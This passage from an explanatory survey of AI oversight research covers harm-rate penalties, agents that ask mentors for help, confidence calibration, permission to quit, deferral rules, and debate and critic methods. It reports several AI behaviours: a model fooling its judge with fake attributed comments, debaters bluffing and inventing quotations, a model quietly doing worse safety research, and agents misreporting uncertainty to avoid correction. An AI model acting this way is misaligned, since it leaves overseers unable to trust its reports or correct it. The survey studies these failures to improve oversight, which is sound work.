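| Target 10% | 10.9 ± 2.7% | 49.0 ± 8.3 | 0.57 ± 0.19 |
| Target 15% | 12.7 ± 3.4% | 55.5 ± 7.6 | 0.49 ± 0.07 |
| No oversight | 21.5 ± 8.2% | 54.0 ± 7.3 | – |
| *Pendragon Rising*: always the fallback | 0.0% | 250.0 ± 80.0 | – |
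| Target 5% | 6.1 ± 1.0% | 316.2 ± 60.9 | 0.89 ± 0.14 |
| Target 10% | 8.2 ± 1.1% | 332.2 ± 41.6 | 0.76 ± 0.07 |
| Target 15% | 12.0 ± 3.6% | 343.3 ± 42.5 | 0.71 ± 0.22 |
| No oversight | 30.0 ± 0.0% | 435.0 ± 0.0 | – |

The violation rates stayed fairly close to their targets. Overman and Bayati attribute the slight overshoot at the 5% target in the first game to the short runs. The agent lost no reward at the 15% target in the first game, but in the second it lost about a fifth even at that target. In the other main test, on a collection of real software problems called SWE-bench, weaker overseers kept a coding agent's rate of planted vulnerabilities near the chosen targets, though the agent solved fewer problems.

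They also compared the method with AUP in a grid world where the risk of harming wildlife varied with the seasons. The agent earned a reward of 70 with an adjustable λ and 62 with a fixed λ, at almost the same rate of harm (about 22.5% of steps). The adjustable penalty let the agent explore more in winter, when there was less wildlife to harm.

### When nobody sees the loss

In the adventure games, Sonnet's count of violations determined both the fallback and the loss. The system therefore had a usable way to judge every action before the agent took it, which a supervisor lacks beyond her expertise. The results show that the update rule works when such a way of judging actions exists.

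Without one, the rule can make matters worse. A harm that nobody recognises is recorded as a safe step and lowers λ. If people notice only one failure in five, the system can settle at a recorded failure rate of 5% while the true rate is 25%. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the recorded loss matter less over time if they average to zero, but the errors from a consistent blind spot do not.

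Delay is a milder problem. If each loss is discovered within D steps, the bound allows at most D more failures. That is tolerable when D is 10, but D is about 3,650 for an agent that chooses one alloy a day and waits ten years for each ageing test.

The bound is also looser when the overseers understand a harmful action poorly. Suppose such an action beats the fallback by 6 points of usefulness, but the overseers understand it so poorly that Δ is only 0.1. The fallback wins only once λ reaches 60, and with η = 0.1 the bound allows about 600 extra failures before then. If the overseers score the two actions identically, no value of λ is high enough, and the theorem excludes this case by assumption.

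Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method for controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. λ rises only after a loss, and every safe step lowers it, so even an agent that starts out fully cautious will gradually become bolder until something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to find out how much tactlessness players will accept in an adventure game, but if the first failure is an explosion, λ will rise too late to prevent it.

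## Asking for help when uncertain

An agent can sometimes avoid the first explosion by asking someone before it acts. Most proposals of this kind use roughly the same loop:

1. The agent picks the action it would take on its own.
2. It estimates how uncertain it is about that action, for example from how little the situation resembles earlier ones.
3. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the agent acts.
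4. Otherwise it asks its mentor. It takes the fallback action while it waits, or if nobody can answer.
5. It remembers the answer, so that it can handle similar situations alone.

Plaut prefers this loop to constant supervision because people are too few and too slow to check every action. But an agent that acts once a second and asks about 1% of its actions will still ask 864 questions a day. For one person to supervise many agents, each agent has to ask less and less often.

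### An agent that gradually stops asking

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can do this safely under certain assumptions. Their agent describes each situation by n numbers and has a set of candidate policies, one of which is the mentor's. It never sees a reward and learns only from the mentor's answers. At each step:

1. The agent predicts the mentor's action by a weighted vote of the candidate policies.
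2. It searches its stored answers for a situation within distance ε of the present one where the mentor took the predicted action.
3. If it finds one, it takes the predicted action.
4. If it finds none, it asks the mentor, does what she would do and stores her answer.
5. At a few randomly chosen steps it also asks in order to correct its votes, and reduces the weight of every policy that predicted wrongly.

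The agent can rely on an old answer because of a form of smoothness called local generalisation. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in situation s, and μ(s, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a there. For any two situations s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

If the agent reuses the mentor's answer for situation s′ in situation s, the risk changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 1 and the distance is 0.001, the old answer adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must measure distances correctly.

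The agent will sometimes predict the mentor's action wrongly. Even then, step 2 ensures that the mentor took the same action somewhere nearby, so each mistake adds at most L × ε to the risk, and the total added risk is at most L × ε × the number of wrong predictions. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of steps. In a longer run the agent makes more mistakes, but ε is smaller, and the risk from each mistake shrinks enough that the total falls.

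| | n = 1, a million steps | n = 1, 100 million steps | n = 10, a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance threshold ε | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.28 |
| Wrong predictions | 32 | 100 | 2 |
| Added risk over the whole run, if L = 1 | 3% | 1% | 53% |
| Share of steps on which the agent asks | 3% | 1% | 53% |

These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the mentor's policy, so they show only the trend. In a ten-dimensional space, the agent would need about 10^44 steps before it asked for help only 1% of the time, because it needs answers from all over the space.

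The earlier proof by Plaut and colleagues covered only safety, while this one also covers reward. It compares separate runs by the mentor and the agent from the same starting point, and splits the agent's shortfall in reward into two parts. One part comes from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have, and the other from choosing worse actions in the situations the agent reaches. To bound the first part, the proof treats any drift away from where the mentor's actions would have led as a catastrophe. The chance of drifting tends to zero as T grows, so even if the agent received no reward after drifting, its average loss per step from drifting would also tend to zero.

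This result holds even with traps, infinitely many situations and no resets of the agent. But Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They compare its need for exact distances to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

Two earlier designs make different trade-offs. Mentee, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed alongside their "Try Everything" lemma, hands control to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from her. Its guarantee compares it only with how the mentor would do from the agent's current situation. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent weighs a finite number of hypotheses about a world with finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues explain that this agent can eventually do better than its mentor, approaching the best possible reward, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions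 and has some chance of taking the best one. If the chemist uses the best of three safe catalysts one time in ten, the agent can learn to use it every time.

### Asking too late in CoinRun

The proofs assume that the agent can tell when it is in unfamiliar territory. CoinRun, a simple video game, has become a standard test of whether real agents can do this. The agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the far right, and by the end the agent collects it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin, the agent jumps over it and runs to the right-hand wall. It still plays competently but pursues the wrong goal, like the maze agent that had learned to seek the green arrow.

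Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help from a second program, which had trained with the coin in random places. To decide when the agent should ask, they first tried five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities it gave to its possible actions. Asking helped, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

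They then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns what normal inputs look like and scores new ones by how much they differ. It did somewhat better than the five measures. But an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the five measures and did about as well as the detector. Its questions at least came early enough for the mentor to lead it to the coin.

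To find out what was going wrong, Trinh and colleagues trained another program, in the changed game, to choose the best moments to ask for help. Given the screen as input, this program asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never when the coin was absent. Given only the agent's internal representation, it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, having learned to ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network probably doesn't represent the coin, since during training the agent could succeed by heading right. A measure of uncertainty that relies on such a network can't detect changes in something the network doesn't represent.

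Plaut summarises newer CoinRun experiments by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent has asked for help. Two simple rules did best. The agent asks either when the probability of its most likely action is too low or with a fixed probability at each step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

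The probability rule did worse than asking at random in 2024 but was among the best in 2026. The change in how control passes may explain this, since asking late does little harm if the mentor can then go back for the coin. Plaut points out that the fixed-probability rule works only because running to the wall is harmless. An agent that has played for a long time without success has probably misunderstood something, so that is a good time to ask. If touching the wall were fatal, many of those questions would come too late.

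The same pattern appears in a wider range of tasks. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask an expert for help, in 19 environments that included grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent had mastered easier versions of the tasks but had never worked with the expert before the test. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Measures based on the agent's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten of the 19 environments.

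Danesh and colleagues also suggest how a designer might choose a rule before deployment, when no expert is available. The designer trains a weak copy of the agent, tests each rule by having the copy ask the full agent for help on the training tasks, and picks the rule that works best. Methods chosen this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. This approach is useful when the weak copy fails in the same way the real agent will. The researchers had to leave out environments where they couldn't match the two closely enough, and a designer has even less chance of matching failures that nobody has seen.

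### What language models know about their own errors

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and these probabilities might indicate how confident it is. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. A model is calibrated if answers given with 80% probability are right 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Earlier work had found that models are well calibrated before they are trained for chat. The chat models in this study were not well calibrated, and the more capable ones were no better calibrated than the weaker ones.

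But the probabilities still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in more capable models. Suppose a model gives every right answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8. It is badly calibrated, but an agent that asked for help whenever the probability was below 0.85 would catch every mistake.

Agents that carry out long tasks are also overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded at 22% of tasks predicted success 77% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after reviewing the finished work. Agents gave the best-calibrated estimates when told to look for bugs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that stated confidence is useful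 for ranking decisions but needs correction before it can be read as a probability.

A developer can make that correction by comparing the model's confidence with its results on questions that have known answers. On questions that nobody can answer, the developer has no results to compare, and a correction learned on easier questions may not apply. The chemist could set her agent's threshold using a thousand familiar reactions and still not know how often the agent is right when it reports 90% confidence about a new catalyst.

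### Telling an agent that it may stop

An agent that notices a problem may still carry on. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, where another language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions are harmless but omit something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all his bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

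Each model did every task three times. The first time, it had only the standard instructions. The second time, the instructions also allowed it to quit. The third time, they required it to quit if, for instance, it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or didn't know enough to judge the consequences. In the bitcoin example, an agent that was allowed but not required to quit noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. With the third set of instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

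A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, the detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, while the simple option raised safety by only 0.17. Models differed greatly:

| Model | Safety, standard → detailed instructions | Helpfulness, standard → detailed instructions | Tasks quit under detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
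| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Part of the safety gain follows automatically from the scoring. Any run without a risky action scores 3, so an agent that quit every task immediately would get a perfect safety score. The small loss of helpfulness is better evidence that the models chose sensibly when to quit. Plaut also notes that the study did not test instructions that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the general emphasis on safety might account for some of the gain.

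*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask the right questions. It hides three to five gaps in each programming or database task, and the agent can fill each gap only by asking a specific question. The score combines the share of gaps the agent uncovers with the share of its questions that uncover one. By the usual formula for such scores, an agent that asked 40 questions to find all four gaps in a task would score only about 18%. Training agents on a version of this score improved both their questions and their results, so developers can at least partly teach agents when to ask.

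Current models often fail to ask about facts they need. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, with some facts missing. The models' first plans were unworkable in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. Their questions uncovered 39–52% of the missing facts that would change the best plan, and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that would not.

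In ToolEmu and both of these benchmarks, a person could supply the missing information, such as which address is right or when a nurse is free. An agent that did perfectly on all three would show that it asks well when somebody knows the answer. Working on a new catalyst is a harder test, because the agent would also have to recognise that the chemist doesn't know the answer.

### A mentor who avoids disaster

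The guarantees have a similar gap. Plaut and colleagues' theorem compares the agent only with its mentor, so an explosion that the mentor would also have caused doesn't count against the agent. Kosoy's theorem avoids this by assuming that the mentor never takes an unsafe action.

In an online discussion, a critic asked Kosoy why anyone should expect such a mentor to exist. A person may act sensibly when left alone, but the agent can change her surroundings until her good sense no longer helps. If the agent is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and asks what to do next, a mentor who doesn't understand reactors could easily choose something disastrous.

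Kosoy replied that the mentor could keep a diary of her reasoning, which the agent would treat as part of the world. The mentor would never build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so an agent that had learned from her would have to write that explanation in the diary before building one. The critic thought this was a demand for transparency under another name. Kosoy answered that designers would not need a separate technique for transparency, because it would follow from the agent learning how the mentor behaves.

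This is a good reply to the worry that the agent will surprise its mentor with a half-built reactor, but it works only if she can tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one. If she can't, the agent may learn that she goes ahead whenever an explanation sounds convincing.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm handles the half-built reactor differently. The agent almost always does what the mentor would do, or something she did in a very similar situation, so it is unlikely to lead her into a situation she wouldn't have reached herself, or to discover anything she wouldn't have. Kosoy's agent can surpass its mentor by choosing more consistently among her actions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find a good action she would never take, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

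The agent may also be unwilling to ask. Plaut accepts that an agent with the wrong goal would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid being corrected. He intends the loop as part of training an agent to be uncertain about its objective, which would give it a reason to ask, not as a way to catch an agent already working against its supervisor.

### When asking makes the decision worse

The basic loop considers only the agent's uncertainty. Research on learning to defer, which Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *MixUCB*, trace to a 2018 paper by Madras and co-authors, also considers how reliable the person is. If a wrong answer costs the same whoever gives it, the agent should defer when

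P(the person is right) > P(the agent is right),

where both probabilities are for the particular decision at hand. An agent that is only 70% sure should still not defer to someone who is right half the time.

Suppose the chemist's agent makes three kinds of decision:

| Kind of decision | Agent is right | Chemist is right |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 95% |
| Depends on what the chemist wants | 60% | 95% |
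| Beyond the chemist's expertise | 70% | 50% |

An ordinary project has 80 routine decisions, 10 that depend on her wishes and 10 beyond her expertise. A frontier project has 40, 10 and 50. The expected number of correct decisions out of 100 is then:

| Rule | Ordinary project | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 89 | 79 |
| Ask whenever the agent is less than 80% sure | 90.5 | 72.5 |
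| Ask only when the chemist is more likely to be right | 92.5 | 82.5 |

With the same agent and chemist, the threshold rule improves the ordinary project and harms the frontier one. The last rule is best in both, but it requires knowing how often the agent and the chemist are each right. One of Kaddour and colleagues' agents was right 22% of the time but estimated 77%, so it would wrongly overrule a chemist who was right half the time. Designers can estimate both rates from past decisions with known outcomes, but a frontier project may have few such decisions.

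MixUCB, the method that Su and colleagues propose, shows the same effect in an agent that learns as it goes. For each available action, the agent calculates upper and lower bounds on the reward, based on its evidence. It then looks at the action with the highest upper bound. If the gap between that action's bounds is at least Δ, the agent asks the expert. Otherwise, it takes the action. Suppose Δ is 0.5 and the catalyst with the highest upper bound has bounds of 0.5 and 0.8. The gap is 0.3, so the agent uses that catalyst. No other catalyst can have a reward above 0.8, so the agent loses at most 0.3. In general, as long as the bounds are correct, any action the agent chooses on its own is at most Δ worse than the best.

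Su and colleagues allow for experts who make mistakes. The probability that the expert chooses an action is proportional to e^(αr), where r is the action's expected reward and α measures her skill. If three actions have expected rewards of 1, 0 and 0, an expert with α = 5 picks the best one about 99% of the time, and her average reward is 0.01 below the maximum. An expert with α = 1 picks it 58% of the time and averages 0.42 below the maximum.

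If the expert's average loss is at most about d/√T, where d is the number of quantities the agent has to learn and T is the number of steps, MixUCB's regret is provably no worse than that of an agent that never asks for help. With d = 6 and ignoring constants, the limit is 0.6 after 100 steps and 0.06 after 10,000. The expert has to be better in a longer run because an agent working alone has more time to learn from its mistakes and make up for them. The comparison therefore assumes that the agent survives those mistakes.

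In a simulation with a noisy expert, agents that could ask her which action to take earned less in total than one that never asked. But they avoided the very low rewards that the agent that never asked sometimes received early on. An agent that instead received accurate predictions for every action earned more than the one that never asked. Asking for an action worked well on two sets of medical data, where the simulated expert always gave the correct diagnosis.

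### When neither side knows

The example of the chemist treated all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that a successful new catalyst is worth 1, an explosion costs 10, and stopping is worth 0. If the probability of success is p, using the catalyst is worth

p − 10(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. An agent that is 70% sure the catalyst is safe should expect to lose 2.3 by using it. The agent is better informed than the chemist, but it still shouldn't go ahead. Nor should it ask her to decide, if she might approve the request out of habit or because the agent seems confident.

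The agent can abstain if stopping is safe. But it then learns nothing, like Liaw and Plaut's agent outside its trusted region, so abstaining is most useful for gaining time for something else.

The agent could use that time to gather information. In their detailed instructions, Bonagiri and colleagues told agents not to quit if they could first learn more through safe actions. Suppose a test on a tiny sample lowers the payoff by 0.2 and always reveals a dangerous catalyst. Testing first and using the catalyst only if it passes is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the test misses a fifth of dangerous catalysts, the plan has a 6% chance of causing an explosion and is worth 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the agent would do better to stop. The test's value depends heavily on its miss rate, which is hard to know for a kind of danger that nobody has encountered.

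The agent could also consult an outside specialist. If the specialist is right 80% of the time and judges the catalyst safe, the agent's confidence should rise from 70% to about 90%, just short of what it needs. A second specialist who agreed would raise it to 97%, as long as the two weren't making the same mistake, as physicists did about the aether.

Finally, the agent can ask about actions it has only imagined. In ReQueST, a method Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2019, the agent first learns a model of how the world responds to actions. It then uses the model to generate imagined sequences of behaviour, which a person rates. Some are sequences to which several reward models give different scores, while others are unusual or look especially good or bad. The agent learns from the ratings before it acts in the real world, so it can find out that people object to an action without taking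 it.

The coffee robot could show its owner an imagined scene in which it knocks over the vase, and she would tell it not to. This works because the robot can predict what will happen to the vase. But if the chemist's agent has never seen an explosion, it may imagine the experiment with the new catalyst ending in an excellent yield, and the chemist will rate it highly.

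## Helping supervisors judge work they could not do

The chemist rates the imagined experiment highly because everything she knows about its outcome comes from the agent. People are often in a similar position with doctors and mechanics, yet they can choose sensibly without learning medicine or engine repair. Similarly, several methods aim to help an AI's supervisor judge work she could not have done herself.

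### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over another when they disagree about something she can't judge. He lists five kinds of evidence, and each works differently when the expert is an AI:

| Evidence | When the expert is an AI |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments for their own views and against each other's | A supervisor can make two AIs argue whenever she likes. |
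| Agreement from other experts | Copies of one model agree because they are copies. |
| Appraisals by other experts, including credentials | Test scores play this role, but somebody had to know the answers to the test. |
| Interests and biases | An AI earns no fee, but its training may have rewarded it for pleasing people. |
| Track record | A supervisor can quickly test an AI on thousands of old questions with known answers. |

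A novice cannot check much of an expert's argument. But she can see when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. When a language model gives such replies, they are almost no evidence of knowledge, since it can write false claims as fluently as true ones.

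Agreement is worth less than it seems. Suppose an AI calls 80% of safe catalysts safe, along with 20% of dangerous ones. If the chemist starts with even odds and the AI calls a catalyst safe, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. When a second AI agrees, she should multiply the odds again by

P(second says safe, given that the first did and the catalyst is safe) / P(second says safe, given that the first did and the catalyst is dangerous).

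If the two AIs make their mistakes independently, this ratio is also 4, and her confidence rises to 94%. If the second AI is a copy of the first, the ratio is 1, and her confidence stays at 80%. Goldman shows that even when the second adviser is not a perfect copy, its agreement adds nothing if it is as likely to agree with the first adviser's wrong answers as with its right ones.

Human experts' conclusions can vary greatly with their interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can often find out who paid for a report, but finding out what a model's training has led it to favour is much harder.

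Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because she may later be able to check answers she can't judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. A person who keeps getting such questions right must know something, even if the novice never learns how they do it. The chemist can test her agent this way on old reactions, as long as it hasn't already read the results. However, its record on familiar reactions may not carry over to a new catalyst, and a claim that an alloy will last ten years takes ten years to check. Even a model that has shown it can do a task may not do it as well next time. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

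### What a working knowledge is worth

Few supervisors are complete novices. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, examines how much their knowledge matters when an agent does the work. It analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

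A language model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she specifies exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and catches the case the script gets wrong. The strictest outcome measure, verified success, required a model to judge that the session had succeeded and to find hard evidence, such as passing tests.

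Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28–33%. When something went wrong, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. In 19% of these sessions, novices gave up with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The gap between occupations was much smaller, with people in software jobs reaching verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in about 26%.

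This is encouraging for supervisors because it suggests that someone who understands a problem can direct work she couldn't do herself, even if she isn't a leading expert. But the study is observational. Anthropic compared sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad type of occupation, yet the experts may still have differed in other ways.

The grading may also link the ratings for expertise and success. One sign of expertise was what the user asked the agent to verify, and passing tests counted as evidence of success. A user who asks for tests could therefore score higher on both, even if the software is no better. Anthropic could not observe whether anybody later used the code. In frontier science, the chemist may also be a novice in the part of the problem that matters, even if she knows a lot about the rest.

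### Two AIs and a weaker judge

Debate builds on Goldman's observation that a novice can learn from how experts answer each other. In the version Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, either a person or another model. Training rewards each AI for convincing the judge. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

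Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and responds to the judge's questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), earlier experiments found that judges were less accurate with such an adviser than with a debate, and that people often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In an experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), stronger advisers won more agreement from judges and made them less accurate. A chemist who relies on one persuasive agent could therefore make worse judgments as the agent improves.

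In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and roughly half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their topic. In the basic experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

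| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement in both debate rows was statistically significant. But random guessing would give 50%, so judges who started at 41.3% could have gained almost nine points by guessing. The final accuracy of 57.6% is better than the 48.8% with a single adviser, but it is too low for a supervisor to rely on in dangerous work such as running a chemical plant.

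When Carro and colleagues pooled the judgements people made after the debate and kept only those with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. A supervisor could therefore act only on confident judgements and choose the fallback action otherwise. Group discussion after the debate worked no better than voting separately.

Debate had mixed results for AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that was alone in having the right answer abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In more diverse panels, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones. This fits Goldman's point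 that agreement among copies is poor evidence.

These debates were about established facts, which the debaters had probably seen in training. If neither debater knows whether an untried catalyst is safe, the chemist may learn only which of them argues better.

### Debate as training

Debate can also shape how a model behaves in the first place. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a smaller model as the judge. Each round of training went as follows:

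1. The model, in the role of Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, in the role of Bob, writes a critique of at most 150 words.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

The judge never saw the correct answers. The researchers used them only for measurement and, in a comparison run, in place of the judge.

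Without Bob, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the height of the peak, because a developer without correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

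The peak was slightly higher too, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the remaining gap.

Debate failed in its own ways. Before the researchers limited the length of critiques, Bob almost always won by impressing the judge with very long ones. Kenton and colleagues expect models to exploit the judge unless the designer restrains them. The length limit prevents this kind of exploitation, but it also prevents Bob from fully explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob began to bluff, even inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply partly offset this.

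In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether or not Alice was right. Bob learned to do this slowly, even though he could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. So a critic may know the truth and still be unable to convey it to someone less capable, and the chemist may be harder to convince about a new reaction than a model is when checking mathematics.

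### One critic may be enough

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose an answer and a critic agree or disagree with it, giving reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, so software could check the answers.

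In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7–16 percentage points compared with hearing only the proposer. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones. The judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided nearly all the gain with less computation.

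In the other two pairings, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer less often when it had a critique, and instead summarised the critic's opinion as testimony. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they have only five pairings. It suggests that before relying on a critic, a supervisor should consider whether the critic knows more than she does and whether she actually checks its claims.

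People can make the same mistake as those judges. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that human fact-checkers relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict alongside either its evidence and reasoning or its confidence. An explanation can therefore make people more likely to accept a wrong verdict. Elasky and colleagues note that in studies from 2022 and 2024, AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but also described some flaws that did not exist.

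A small calculation shows what a critic can add. Suppose the chemist's agent is 70% likely to be right that a catalyst is safe. A critic objects to 60% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If it doesn't object, the probability that the catalyst is safe rises to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 82%.

That is a real improvement, but still below the 91% she needed when an explosion was ten times as bad as a success was good. If the critic shares the agent's blind spots, it objects to right recommendations as often as to wrong ones, so she learns nothing when it doesn't object.

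A critique is most useful when it contains something the judge can check independently. In the programming problems, a critic could provide an input that made the program fail, and anyone who traced the program on that input would see the failure. A warning that a catalyst may decompose under pressure could be just as true, but the chemist might have to run the dangerous experiment to check it.

### Splitting a question until someone can answer it

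A supervisor who can't judge a whole argument may be able to judge a small piece of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to some software. A second AI reviews the change and claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes a single step, which calls a library of existing code, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the one documented. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the change.

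Debate can save a supervisor much of the work of checking a long argument. If two debaters repeatedly halve a disputed argument of a million steps and keep the half that contains the alleged error, they reach a single step after 20 rounds, and the supervisor checks only that step. In a related method, iterated amplification, people and AI assistants build answers to hard questions from answers to easier ones, and a model is then trained on the answers they build.

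But the debater looking for the error has to know which half contains it. Suppose a standard test has proved that a 600-digit number has factors other than 1 and itself. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater can easily refute the whole claim with the test, so she knows that at least one half is false. But to say which half, she might have to find a factor, and that could take far more computing power than she has.

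A long argument can contain an error that the judge is unlikely to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in practice when people debated physics questions. Random checks don't solve it. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 100 steps at random finds the error only 10% of the time. A sound argument of the same length would look almost identical to the judge.

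Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules for the debate. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden an error where neither of them can find it, Bob can assign low probabilities to her claims, and she cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable, so Bob no longer has to find the error. They prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using about as much computation as she does.

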